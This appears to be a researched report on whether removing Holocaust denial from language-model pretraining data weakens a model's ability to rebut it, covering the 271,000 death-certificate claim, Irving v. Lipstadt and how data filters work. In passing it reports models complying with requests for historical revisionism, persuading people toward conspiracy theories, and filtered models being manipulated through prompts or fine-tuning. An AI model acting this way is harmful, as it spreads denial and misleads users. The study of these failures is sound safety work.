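# Does removing Holocaust denial from pretraining data weaken a model's ability to rebut it?

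## Holocaust denial, pretraining data and the two positions on filtering

The Holocaust was the murder of around six million Jews by Nazi Germany and its accomplices during the Second World War. Holocaust denial is the claim that this genocide did not happen, or that its scale, methods or intent differed from what the evidence shows. Denial circulates in books, on websites and on social media. Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on text gathered largely from the internet. They can filter denial out of that text to make a model less likely to repeat it, or leave it in so that the model can recognise and answer denial arguments.

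*The Mnemonic Paradox* (Makhortykh, 2026) reports a 2025 survey of 1,000 people each in the United States and Germany, in which 18.6% of American and 12.7% of German respondents had used chatbots to learn about the Holocaust. Makhortykh notes that a search engine sends users to other sites, whereas a chatbot answers them directly, so they have little reason to check the links. The same question about filtering arises for denial of other genocides.

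### What counts as denial

The *Working definition of Holocaust denial and distortion* describes denial as speech and propaganda that reject "the historical reality and the extent of the extermination of the Jews". The International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA), an intergovernmental body, adopted it by consensus on 10 October 2013. The definition has no legal force, but the United Nations General Assembly used it in a January 2022 resolution condemning denial.

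Some Holocaust deniers claim that the whole event never happened. Many claim that the accepted Jewish death toll is far too high. Others question the means of killing, above all the gas chambers, though IHRA also names mass shooting, starvation and torture. Others accept that many Jews died but deny that the Nazis intended a genocide. IHRA also includes the accusation that Jews invented or exaggerated the Holocaust for political or financial gain.

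IHRA has a separate heading, "distortion", for acts such as excusing collaborators or blaming Jews for their own genocide. Claims about the death toll can fall under either heading, since denying the "extent" of the extermination counts as denial, while grossly minimising the number of victims counts as distortion. The boundary matters little for training data, so "Holocaust denial" here covers both. *Elon Musk Gives Antisemites a Chance to Rewrite History*, an article in the Weaponized Spaces newsletter, treats denial as a continuum on which doubts about figures and methods prepare readers to doubt the central facts.

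Much Holocaust denial material is polite in tone. *Holocaust Denial*, a profile by the Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC), an American civil-rights organisation, describes deniers who present themselves as scholars and truth seekers, and one denial group that has put a free encyclopedia online. Denial text like this argues for the deniers' claims. Debunking text states the same claims to refute them, so the two share much of their vocabulary.

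People outside the company that built a model usually don't know how much denial text it was trained on. UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency, has warned that AI tools may be trained on denial websites, according to IHRA's *New UNESCO report warns that Generative AI threatens Holocaust memory*. Denial could also enter training data more directly, through posts solicited from users. When Elon Musk asked users of his platform X for "divisive facts" to train his chatbot Grok, Weaponized Spaces found many replies that denied the Holocaust or understated its death toll. Those replies may or may not have entered Grok's training data.

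### How a model learns from text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its basic task is next-token prediction, which means assigning a probability to every token that could come next, given the tokens so far. During training, software adjusts the model's weights, the numerical settings inside it, to make the token that actually came next more probable in future predictions. The usual measure of error, the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct token. A probability of 1% gives a loss of about 4.6, and a probability of 50% gives about 0.7.

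Training a model on a document that contains the sentence "The Holocaust did not happen" makes it slightly more likely to finish "The Holocaust did not" with "happen", even if the document quotes the sentence to refute it. But the model also learns from the surrounding words, which are different in a refutation. After training on enough debunking text, it becomes more likely to follow a denial claim with a refutation. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* that ordinary next-token prediction ties the ability to understand a kind of text to the ability to produce it. Much of the dispute over filtering comes from this connection.

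*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review with more than 100 expert contributors, describes the stages of AI development. Developers first collect and clean the data. During pretraining, the model then processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which can continue a text but is not yet much of an assistant. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by fine-tuning it on example answers, then rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. The finished chatbot may also have web access and a separate filter that blocks harmful inputs or outputs.

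Developers apply pretraining filters before the model starts learning. In the simplest setup, a word list or a classifier (a small model that sorts text into categories) scores each document, and the developer deletes those above a threshold. To reverse this decision later, the developer has to train the model further or retrain it from scratch.

### Toxic, antisemitic and denial text

What such a filter deletes depends on the category it looks for, and three categories tend to run together in discussions of harmful data.

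Toxic text is abusive or hostile in tone. Perspective, a scoring service from Google and its sister unit Jigsaw, defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to drive people out of a discussion. Antisemitic text expresses hostility or prejudice towards Jews. The definition that IHRA adopted in 2016, which AJC's *The Working Definition of Antisemitism* reproduces, describes antisemitism as "a certain perception of Jews" and includes Holocaust denial among its forms. Denial text makes false claims about a historical event and can do so in any tone.

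On IHRA's account, all denial is antisemitic, but plenty of antisemitic text has nothing to do with the Holocaust, and most rudeness on the internet has nothing to do with Jews. Text can also be antisemitic without being rude. Mihaljević and Steffen (2023), in *How toxic is antisemitism?*, ran Perspective on about 3,600 German-language posts and a few single sentences. "The Holocaust did not happen" scored 0.13 for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1, while a sentence condemning the Holocaust for its contempt for humanity scored 0.79. Across the whole set of posts, those critical of antisemitism also scored higher than those endorsing it in almost every category.

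This matters for pretraining because companies including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used Perspective to help cut harmful training data, according to a Jigsaw manager quoted in Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023). Perspective's last day will be 31 December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) audited four other pretraining filters and found that the filters often missed explicit hate speech while flagging text that human annotators would mostly have kept.

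### Four abilities that a filter may affect differently

Saying that a model "handles" Holocaust denial well can mean that it recognises denial, rebuts it, refuses to discuss it, or does not produce it unprompted. Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at another.

Recognition means identifying a statement as denial, even when the wording is coded or polite. Refusals are easy to mistake for failures of recognition. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (2025) tested whether models could say if social media posts were antisemitic, and some models declined to classify posts. Llama 8B, a small open model from Meta, declined most often. A prompt that guided it through the reasoning step by step reduced its refusals almost to zero, which suggests that they had masked whatever ability it had.

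Rebutting a claim means explaining what is wrong with it and giving the evidence against it, which is harder for a model than recognizing the claim. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, asked five chatbots "Did the Holocaust happen?" Some answers also refuted the premise of the question, and only two chatbots, Copilot and Gemini, cited sources. A bare "yes" is correct, but it gives someone who has just read a denial pamphlet no evidence against the pamphlet's claims.

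Refusal probably depends least on pretraining data, because developers can train it in afterwards. The closest evidence is from medicine, where Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from pretraining and found that they could still train the models to behave as intended on medical topics. A model with no denial text in its pretraining could presumably also learn to decline questions about denial. That would keep it from endorsing denial, but it would also leave some users' honest questions unanswered. REFRAME's *AI, Holocaust Distortion and Education* (2024), from a project on digital Holocaust memory, describes the restrictions built into AI systems as a dilemma for teaching, and calls for large-scale digitisation of Holocaust material so that good data is available.

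Filtering ought to help most with the model's own output, since a model trained on less denial has less of it to imitate. But not every falsehood about the Holocaust starts as denial text. Makhortykh and Elizaveta Kuznetsova use the term "routine Holocaust distortion" for errors in replies to conventional requests, for instance because a model invents details. Deleting every denial website from the training data would not stop it from doing so. Another common failure is writing denial on request. In *SocialHarmBench* (2025), a test built from politically harmful requests, open models were most likely to comply with requests for historical revisionism.

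### The case for removing denial text

People who favour removal argue that a model closely follows its training data. In an extreme example, *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) trained models from scratch on Polish text from before 1918 and prompted two of them with a phrase of the period, "The Jewish question in Galicia". The smaller model produced a stock figure of hostile journalism, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger one imitated a demographic study and made up the numbers, giving 700,000 foreign Jews in one line and 82,000 for the whole province three lines away. This shows that a prompt could draw out the prejudice, but because the prompt named the topic and there is only one such sample, it doesn't show how often the prejudice would appear. Still, the larger model's sober tone and false statistics look much like modern denial.

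On this view, post-training comes too late. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Pretraining* that unsafe patterns are hard to remove once a model has learned them. The best evidence that filtering works better than post-training comes from weapons-related science. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models with and without documents on dangerous biology, then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on that subject. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning, more than ten times what post-training safeguards could withstand, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

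Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained matched pairs of models at the AI company Anthropic and found a smaller effect. Filtering lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed a third of the margin above chance. The effect may grow with model size, since Rathi and Radford found that their largest filtered models were as weak on medical text as unfiltered models trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power.

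For denial, the argument is that a model cannot repeat a misquoted document it was never trained on, however ingenious the prompt. This is partly persuasive, but has two weaknesses. First, the resistance that O'Brien and colleagues measured is most useful when an attacker would struggle to find the missing text. They note that their biology documents came from an earlier project, whose datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. Denial text is free, and there is an encyclopedia of it online. Second, their filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone placed it in the prompt. A user can do the same with a denial pamphlet, so a filtered model may still endorse a claim that was not in its pretraining data.

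### The case for keeping it

The case against filtering is that people will bring denial claims to a chatbot whatever its developers have deleted, and the model will have to respond. Wang and colleagues argue that discarding risky text leaves models less able to recognise and respond to risky inputs, and they have experimental support for this in the case of toxic language. Denial may well be harder to recognise than toxic language, because insults are usually identifiable from their wording. Deniers offer 271,000 as the true death toll, a figure they take from a misrepresented document, and it looks like any other number to a model that has never seen the claim.

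O'Brien and colleagues discuss two projects, one by Maini and colleagues, in which models pretrained without toxic or otherwise harmful text were sometimes easier to manipulate through prompts than unfiltered models, even after safety training. To reconcile this with their own results, O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small set of documents, but fails for propensities such as rudeness or a readiness to comply with harmful requests.

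Holocaust denial does not fit neatly on either side of that line. Its individual claims are precise and come from a fairly narrow literature, like facts about a virus, but siding with those claims is closer to a propensity. The evidence needed to rebut them is mostly in histories, archives and trial records, which a careful filter would keep. Debunking text might also teach a model the denial claims along with the answers. If it does, and if filters keep it, the argument for keeping denial text is much weaker.

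Keeping Holocaust denial in the pretraining data is risky in any case, because a model that can set out an argument to refute it can also set it out to convince people. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers prompted the same frontier models to argue for conspiracy theories with some participants and against them with others. The models persuaded participants in both directions, and participants rated the AI that argued for the conspiracy more favourably on several measures. However, arguing against it had a larger effect on what people were willing to post in public.

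### The missing comparison

A direct test of these positions would train matched models with and without denial text and score their rebuttals. As of October 2026, no research group appears to have published such an experiment. Comparing commercial chatbots is no substitute. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers had said they filter harmful content from pretraining data, but that none had given precise details of what or how much they removed.

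*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) provides indirect evidence from a study in which a model argued with people about the shooting in Butler, Pennsylvania, on 13 July 2024. The shooting happened after the model's training data ended, so the model could not have read any conspiracy theories about it, or any rebuttals, in pretraining. All its information about the event came from the prompt, which contained confirmed facts from several major news outlets and a short list of the rumours in circulation. So a model can at least argue against false claims that are new to it when given the facts. But this model had presumably read a great deal about earlier shootings and the conspiracy theories about them, while a model trained without any denial text would have no comparable exposure to the tactics of Holocaust deniers.

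## What a model must know to rebut a denial claim

Deniers often cite a Red Cross document to claim that only about 271,000 people died in the Holocaust. The document is real, but it counts death certificates for prisoners of 13 camps. The Nazis and their accomplices murdered about six million Jews. According to Weaponized Spaces, this claim was by far the most common form of denial in the replies to Musk's request for Grok training data. It is a useful test case because a model can know the correct death toll and still be unable to explain why the document gives a lower number.

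### The count of death certificates

The figure of 271,301 comes from the Special Registry Office in Bad Arolsen, Germany, which has issued death certificates for prisoners of Nazi concentration camps since 1949. Full Fact's *Red Cross documents do not undermine official Holocaust death toll* (2019) identifies it as the total from a 1979 list of these certificates. The number is associated with the Red Cross because the office draws on a large archive in the same town that the International Committee of the Red Cross managed until 2012. The Red Cross told Full Fact that it accepts the Holocaust as fact and does not dispute the official death toll.

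Arolsen Archives' *Fact check* explains that the office issues a death certificate only if a relative applies and it finds enough documents about the death. This leaves many victims out of the count. Where the Nazis killed a whole family, there was often nobody left to apply. The camps never registered prisoners whom the SS sent straight to their deaths, and the Nazis destroyed many of the records they did keep. The office is also not responsible for certifying deaths in ghettos, extermination camps or mass shootings. The list covers 13 camps, while the archive told Full Fact that there were "well over 1,200" sites of imprisonment and murder across Nazi Europe.

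The number also grows over time, because the office still issues up to 1,000 new certificates a year. Some deniers share a 1984 version of the document, which they say shows 280,000 deaths, according to AAP FactCheck's *Holocaust falsehood resurfaces amid rise in anti-Semitism*. The total grew by about 9,000 between 1979 and 1984, which makes sense for a count of certificates but not for a count of people who died before the war ended in 1945. It is also not a count of Jews, since the certificates are for prisoners in general and the camps held many people who were not Jewish.

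No single document gives the figure of six million. US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *How Many People did the Nazis Murder?* builds it up from four groups of victims:

- about 2.7 million Jews at five killing centres, which the Germans created to murder Jews with poison gas
- about 2 million in mass shootings and related massacres, in more than 1,500 cities, towns and villages
- between 800,000 and 1 million in ghettos, labour camps and concentration camps
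- at least 250,000 in other violence, for example in riots and on forced marches

The registry office's remit excludes nearly all of the first two groups, about 4.7 million people. The Germans murdered approximately 435,000 Jews at the Belzec killing centre alone, more than the deniers' total for the whole genocide.

Several independent kinds of evidence support these numbers. Hundreds of thousands of pages of German documents survive, and the transports to the killing centres are among the best-documented parts of the genocide. Historians also use records made by Jews and resistance groups, and studies of the population before and after the war. The population studies are particularly useful against the 271,000 claim because they don't depend on whether camps registered their victims. The museum's four groups add up to between 5.75 and 5.95 million, and some of the figures are minimums,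 so a careful rebuttal uses the figure "about six million" and includes the reasons nobody can give an exact count.

### Four kinds of knowledge

A model needs four kinds of knowledge to answer the claim in full, and it can learn them from different documents.

| Kind of knowledge | In the 271,000 example | Documents that carry it |
|---|---|---|
| The history | How and where the Nazis and their accomplices murdered about six million Jews | Encyclopedias, histories, archives, trial records |
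| The claim as deniers word it | The false statement that a Red Cross list gives the true death toll | Denial text, forum posts, debunking text that quotes them |
| The error or trick | Passing off certificates from 13 camps as a count of all deaths | Debunking text, court judgments, expert reports |
| The codes | "271k" and the jokes that deniers build on it | Forum and social media posts, databases of hate symbols |

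Historical knowledge supplies most of the rebuttal, but a model that knew only the history might call the document a forgery because it conflicts with everything else the model had learned. The Arolsen Archives confirm that the document is genuine, so a denier could then show that the model was wrong about it. A more capable model that knew the camps did not register people whom they gassed on arrival might infer on its own that any list of registered deaths would fall far short of the actual death toll.

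Knowing how deniers word the claim helps a model anticipate the arguments that follow it. According to ADL's *271k*, many deniers add that most of the 271,000 died of typhus or hunger in the chaos caused by Allied bombing in the last year of the war. But the Germans began killing Jews with gas at extermination camps in 1941, and they starved prisoners deliberately. ADL also traces the claim to an older one from the 1950s, when the West German far right falsely claimed that the Red Cross had put the number of Jewish victims at no more than 300,000. The Red Cross has repeatedly refuted this. Deniers credit Ernst Zündel, a denier in Canada, with finding the 1979 document in the 1980s. He used it, unsuccessfully, to defend himself in court over a pamphlet that repeated the older figure.

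The meaning of a code is harder to guess. In one meme that ADL describes, a pizza-shop worker tells a customer who orders six million pizzas that he can make 271,000 at most. The meme implies that nobody could have murdered six million Jews in so short a time, but the Germans murdered approximately 925,000 at Treblinka alone. A model that didn't know the code would read the meme as a joke about pizza. A model also has to recognize when 271 isn't a code, which is usually the case.

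### Whether debunking text can supply all four

Deleting denial text need not leave a model ignorant of denial claims if it can learn them from debunking text. This inference is well supported for the 271,000 claim. Full Fact's article opens with the claim, and ADL's entry quotes the slogans and describes the memes. Even a very short refutation can contain most of what a model needs. Birdwatch Archive (2024) preserves an X user's two-sentence note giving the false figure, its source and the reason it is wrong. Together, these pages and the museum's cover all four kinds of knowledge, but filters do not reliably keep them.

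The inference is weaker for new codes. The 1979 document had been in circulation for decades, but "271k" became popular shorthand only around 2024, according to ADL. Campaigners and fact-checkers can explain a code only after it has spread. If a model's training data ends after a code spreads but before anyone explains it, the only documents that contain the code are posts by people using it. It is uncertain how much filtering would weaken the model's ability to recognize such a code, because a classifier that wasn't trained on the code may let those posts through. A code that appears after the training data ends is missing from both filtered and unfiltered data.

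Fringe variants are a different problem. AAP FactCheck's *False claim twists truth about Auschwitz death numbers* examines a post claiming that more Christians than Jews died at Auschwitz. The post shows a page from a convicted denier's book, which relies on surviving death certificates. Camp records covered only registered prisoners, so they leave out the Jews whom the SS murdered on arrival. The 271,000 claim uses the same trick, and a model that understood one could probably recognize the flaw in the other. The book is titled "Holocaust Encyclopedia", as is the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's reference work, so a model or a filter could not tell from the title alone whether a text was denial.

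A variant that relies on an unfamiliar trick may have no published refutation, since fact-checkers mostly write about claims that have gone viral. Keeping denial text in the training data would then teach a model the denier's argument but not a rebuttal. The model might recognise the argument more readily when a user raised it, but it is unclear whether it would be better prepared to respond or just more likely to agree, and adding more denial text would not ensure that it was better prepared.

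The same imbalance can arise in languages with little debunking text. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum offers its encyclopedia of more than 850 articles in 19 languages, which leaves out most of the world's languages. Anyone can translate "only 271,000 died" in seconds, but explaining what the certificates are takes much longer to translate. A multilingual model can presumably use some of the history it learned in English when it answers in another language. English text is less likely to teach it that language's slang and wordplay, so a filter that removed denial posts in that language could remove most of the text the model would learn the codes from.

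### Irving v. Lipstadt

Some denial works are far more elaborate than a meme, and people have had to read them closely to rebut them. The best-known example is a libel case in London. David Irving, a British writer on the Third Reich, sued the American historian Deborah Lipstadt and her publisher, Penguin, because her book *Denying the Holocaust* called him a denier. English law put the burden on Lipstadt to prove that what she had written was true.

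Irving said that he disputed "the means, the scale, the dates and other minutiae" of the Holocaust rather than the whole event, Sebba (2000) reported during the trial in *A second world war of words*. The defence turned to Richard Evans, a Cambridge historian of modern Germany, to show that Irving was distorting the evidence rather than interpreting it. Evans compared Irving's books with the original sources cited in their footnotes, according to History News Network's *Richard Evans*.

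The resulting report, Evans's *David Irving, Hitler and Holocaust Denial*, is 740 pages long. It examines Irving's positions on the number of Jews killed, the gas chambers and the systematic nature of the extermination, then presents case studies of single sources, including an entry in Joseph Goebbels's diary and a minute by Heinrich Himmler. Another chapter, on Irving's account of the bombing of Dresden, has a section headed "Falsification of statistics". This work is slow because a misleading footnote can look sound until someone checks the document it cites.

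*Irving V. Lipstadt*, an encyclopedia entry on the case, records that the defence called no Holocaust survivors and that Lipstadt did not testify. Her lawyers wanted the court to examine Irving's writing, not whether the Holocaust happened. On 11 April 2000, after 32 days in court, Mr Justice Gray found that Irving had "persistently and deliberately misrepresented and manipulated historical evidence", according to the judgment as quoted in *Irving v Penguin Books & Lipstadt*, an online archive of the trial. Lipstadt, paraphrasing the judge, told PBS that no thinking person could question the existence of the gas chambers, which Irving denied.

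Evans had to read Irving to write his report, but he was not a specialist in denial. In Holocaust Denial on Trial's *Day 19 Transcript*, he tells the court that he had "not really confronted the phenomenon until this case". He already knew German history and how to work with archives, and he read the denial works when the task required it. A language model would similarly learn the history in pretraining and encounter the denial text only in a user's prompt.

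The comparison has limits, because Evans could follow a footnote to the original source, while a chatbot may have only the paragraph a user pasted in. Still, nobody has to repeat most of his work. His report and the trial transcripts are online, and a model trained on them can learn both what Irving claimed and how he misused his sources.

### Exposing deniers without debating them

Lipstadt was among the first in the Jewish community to confront deniers' arguments instead of ignoring them, according to Sebba, but she refuses to debate the deniers themselves. She wrote in her book, "The deniers want to be thought of as 'the other side'," and argued that sharing a stage with them gives them that standing. Critics called her refusal inconsistent with the free pursuit of ideas. She answered that they were treating all views as equally worthy, and that a university must first distinguish ideas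 of lasting quality from those with none.

She held to this position even when it meant giving up television coverage. When her book about the trial came out in 2005, the American network C-SPAN wanted to broadcast her talk at Harvard alongside one by Irving. She told the network it could not cover her talk on those terms, and a producer replied that it planned to broadcast Irving anyway. In her article for The New York Sun, *Why I Said 'No' to C-Span*, she compared the pairing to asking NASA scientists to debate people who think the moon landing took place on a sound stage. She was happy to discuss real historical questions, such as when the Nazis decided to murder Europe's Jews.

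A chatbot that presented the denier's case and the historians' case as two perspectives would give denial the standing that Lipstadt wanted to withhold, even if every sentence in its answer were accurate. A model can explain exactly what is wrong with the 271,000 figure without presenting the death toll as a matter of debate. Her argument doesn't justify staying silent, though, because the user has usually seen the claim already, much as C-SPAN's viewers were going to see Irving whether or not Lipstadt appeared.

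### Answering the facts or exposing the technique

Two psychologists ran six online experiments with 1,773 participants to measure what happens when nobody replies to a science denier, and which kind of reply works best. Five experiments were about vaccination and one was about climate change. Participants heard or read a denier's arguments, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to receive no rebuttal, a factual rebuttal, a rebuttal that exposed the denier's technique, or one that did both. For instance, if the denier demanded a vaccine that was 100% safe, a factual rebuttal would cite the vaccine's safety record, while a technique rebuttal would point out that no medical product can meet that standard.

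The researchers measured changes in attitudes and intentions in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 is medium. Factual rebuttal reduced the denier's influence by 0.21 on attitudes and 0.33 on intentions. Exposing the denier's technique reduced it by 0.31 on both. Combining the two was not clearly better than using one, and neither backfired, even among people who already distrusted vaccines. The denier did the most damage when nobody replied. The difference between having an advocate and having none was 0.49 for attitudes and 0.57 for intentions.

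These results give Lipstadt's refusal some support, because in five of the six experiments the debate usually left the audience worse off even when an advocate took part. The psychologists concluded that it is better for an advocate to refuse if that gets the debate cancelled. But a chatbot's refusal to discuss the 271,000 claim doesn't cancel a debate, so it is closer to the condition in which the denier spoke and nobody answered. The experiments measured immediate effects and did not involve the Holocaust, where beliefs may be more closely tied to hostility towards a group.

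The findings also bear on what a filter can safely remove. Science deniers use the same few techniques on many topics: fake experts, impossible expectations, conspiracy theories, misrepresentation and selective evidence. The 271,000 claim misrepresents a document and selects 13 camps out of more than 1,200 sites. A model could learn to spot both techniques from articles about vaccines, without reading any Holocaust denial. It would still need to learn what the certificates were, because people won't be persuaded that the evidence is selective unless they can see what was left out.

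### A model that argued against antisemitic beliefs

The most direct evidence that a language model can do this kind of work comes from *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, an ADL-supported study by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues. In January 2025 they recruited 1,224 American adults who thought at least one of six antisemitic conspiracy theories was more likely true than false. Each participant explained in their own words the theory they rated highest, gave their evidence for it and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

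One group then discussed the belief with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A control group talked to Claude about working from home. A third group did the same, then received a message saying that an AI had judged their belief to be a conspiracy theory and that such theories are dangerous.

The debunking conversation lowered confidence by 13.1 points more than the control conversation, a fall of 16% from the starting level. It lowered confidence by 9.3 points more than the warning message, which only labelled the belief a conspiracy theory and had less than a third of the effect. The debunking conversation worked less well on people with the strongest antisemitic conspiracy beliefs. It did not improve attitudes to Jews overall, but it raised favourability by 7.3 points, relative to the control, among the 266 participants who started out unfavourable.

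About 900 participants returned roughly five weeks later. Rabb and colleagues estimate that 49% of the original effect was still detectable. The debunking group's average confidence fell from 82.3 before the conversation to 67.4 just after it, and rose only to 70.3 at follow-up. Much of the apparent fading came from the control group, whose confidence fell without any debunking.

One of the six items tested was Holocaust denial, worded as a claim that the historical evidence for the Holocaust is "unreliable or exaggerated". The surviving German documents, testimony and population studies refute this claim. It was the least popular item, with 267 people rating it above the midpoint. Participants discussed only their highest-rated theory, so fewer than 267 must have talked to Claude about the Holocaust. The researchers found the same pattern of results for each theory separately, but the estimate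 for denial is based on fewer people than the main estimate.

Claude's prompt included the participant's belief and rating, along with instructions to be ambitious, use simple language and focus on facts instead of scolding, but it contained no historical information. The participant's own explanation was the first message. Claude apparently had to draw its evidence from its training, whereas in the study of the Butler shooting the prompt supplied confirmed facts from news reports. That evidence seems to be what persuades people. Rabb and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the factual content of a model's replies accounts for most of the effect.

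The participants' arguments were also hard to predict. Of the claims made in support of the Holocaust item, 48% came from only one participant each. Debunking pages are unlikely to cover them all, so Claude probably relied on general knowledge of the history for many of its replies. Outsiders don't know how much denial text was in its training data, so they can't tell from the experiment whether that text helped.

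## What pretraining filters remove and what they miss

A filter aimed at Holocaust denial has to distinguish between documents such as a polite, journal-style essay arguing for a death toll of 271,000, a forum post full of antisemitic slurs, a survivor's testimony, and a fact-checker's page that quotes the 271,000 claim to refute it. A developer who wants a model to rebut denial needs the filter to keep the testimony and the fact-check, whether or not it removes the essay and the post.

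Developers built most filters to catch pornography or abuse, not false history. The table shows the likely outcome for each document, based on how the filters work and on tests of similar text.

| Filter | Polite denial essay | Slur-filled post | Survivor's testimony | Debunking page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked web addresses | Stays unless its site is on the list | Stays unless its site is on the list | Stays | Stays |
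| Word list | Stays | Goes | May go | May go |
| Toxicity classifier | Usually stays | Usually goes | May go | May go |
| Topic classifier for the Holocaust | Goes | Stays if it never mentions the Holocaust | Goes | Goes |
| Intent classifier for denial | Usually goes | Goes if it denies the Holocaust | Stays | Usually stays |

### Blocked web addresses

The simplest filter is a list of websites to exclude. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes one such list, originally made for universities to block websites, which the Falcon developers applied to their web data. Of its about 4.6 million addresses, more than 4.5 million were adult sites. The category for hate and racism had 390, fewer than one in 10,000, so the list would catch a denial essay only if the site hosting it was listed. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024), a study of how to clean open training data, likewise notes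 that address lists may remove pornography effectively but do not directly deal with other toxic text.

Address lists also produce large errors, because each entry covers a whole site. The Falcon team tested its list on 832 million pages, and it matched 6.04 million, or 0.73%. Fewer than 100 wrongly listed sites accounted for a significant part of what the list removed. Some were blogging platforms, which the team took off the list. That saved many harmless pages, but a denier's blog on one of those platforms would also get past the list.

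A blocklist that historians compiled for this purpose would work better, because it could include the deniers' encyclopedia and their main publishers without blocking museums and fact-checkers. It would still miss an essay from one of those sources if someone pasted it into a forum.

### Word lists

A word list flags any sentence or document that contains a listed term. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) tested two well-known lists on samples from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the text for language models. They used the Shutterstock list, which is mostly sexual vocabulary, and a version of HateBase, a list of hate terms. Google's researchers had used the Shutterstock list to build C4, a widely used corpus. The Shutterstock list flagged between 1.6% and 4.2% of the sentences that named people, depending on the group, and HateBase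 flagged less than 1%.

The terms that most often triggered the Shutterstock list included "sex" and "nude", and those that most often triggered the HateBase list included "slave" and "married to". A survivor's account of slave labour and of standing nude at a selection could trigger both lists, while a denier can write about death certificates without using any of these terms.

A developer could instead filter for denial itself, using a list of terms such as "gas chambers" and "271,000". An experiment on a different topic suggests that such a list would also remove unrelated documents. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used terms such as "Superintelligence" and "The Terminator" to find writing about AI systems that turn against people. It labelled 529 documents, 230 of them the kind to be removed, and aimed for a list that would catch all 230 while removing less than 10% of the training data.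 The resulting list also caught documents on software, biology, and military and government subjects, and the terms it matched most often were ordinary technical ones such as "machine learning".

Writing about the Holocaust makes up far less than ten per cent of a whole corpus, so a blocklist allowed to remove up to ten per cent could still remove nearly all of it, including testimony and pages that debunk denial.

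### Toxicity classifiers

Lowering a toxicity filter's threshold removes more abuse but also more harmless text. In Mihaljević and Steffen's test, Perspective scored the plain denial at 0.13 and the condemnation of the Holocaust at 0.79. A threshold of 0.8, which Stranisci and Hardmeier chose in line with earlier research, would keep both sentences. A threshold of 0.5 would delete the condemnation and keep the denial. Any threshold low enough to delete the denial would also delete the condemnation.

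Two sentences are too few to generalize from, but Mihaljević and Steffen found related problems across their German posts. At a threshold of 0.5, Perspective would have missed about a third of the explicitly antisemitic posts and more than half of the posts that used codes or exploited the memory of the Holocaust, for instance by comparing vaccine rules to Nazi persecution. When the researchers replaced the words for Jews with "globalist" in 89 explicitly antisemitic posts, the number scoring above 0.5 for toxicity fell from 69 to 49.

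Adding "#Juden" ("#Jews") to the end of posts raised most scores. The effect was large for some short posts and almost absent for posts over 2,000 characters. A filter may therefore be less likely to remove a long testimony than a short one, at least if the classifier scores the whole document at once instead of sentence by sentence.

A more recent study, *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), tested more products on English text. It sent over five million queries to five commercial moderation services between March and August 2024. Of its four datasets, ToxiGen is the closest match to polite denial because it consists largely of machine-written statements that demean a group without using slurs. Perspective missed 75% of the hateful statements in ToxiGen, but only 21% in a dataset of longer, openly abusive comments.

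A lower threshold would have helped with ToxiGen. Perspective scores a randomly chosen hateful statement higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 83% of the time, so it ranked statements much better than it classified them. But it ranked the two Holocaust sentences in the wrong order, which a lower threshold cannot correct.

Accuracy also varies widely between products. Google's separate moderation service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jews, though only 200 were hateful, so at least 185 of the flags were mistakes. On a measure of how well each service distinguished hateful from harmless text about Jews, Google's service scored 49%, Perspective 81% and OpenAI's service 86%, where 50% is chance.

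A filter might miss even a slur-filled post. Stranisci and Hardmeier compared the classifier that cleaned Dolma, an open training corpus, with profanity-check, the tool that cleaned an older corpus called the Pile. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the Dolma classifier flagged. Some safety classifiers barely target hate. According to *Toxicity of the Commons*, the developers of Gopher, an early DeepMind model, filtered its data with Google SafeSearch, which mainly removes pornography.

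### Using a hateful statement and mentioning it

Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. Someone who writes "Jews are born greedy" uses the statement to insult Jews, while someone who writes that this charge goes back to medieval stereotypes mentions it in order to reject it. Debunking pages and court judgments on deniers have to mention the claims they refute, and a survivor may repeat what a guard shouted.

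In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models and classifiers could distinguish using hateful language from mentioning it. They paired hateful statements with experts' replies to them. GPT-4, then among the best models available, wrongly judged that 20% of the replies were using the hateful language. When the task was to detect hate speech, GPT-4 flagged 9% of the replies and Perspective's toxicity score flagged 20%. GPT-4's errors were most common in replies that defended Jews, at 12%, compared with less than 1% in replies that defended migrants.

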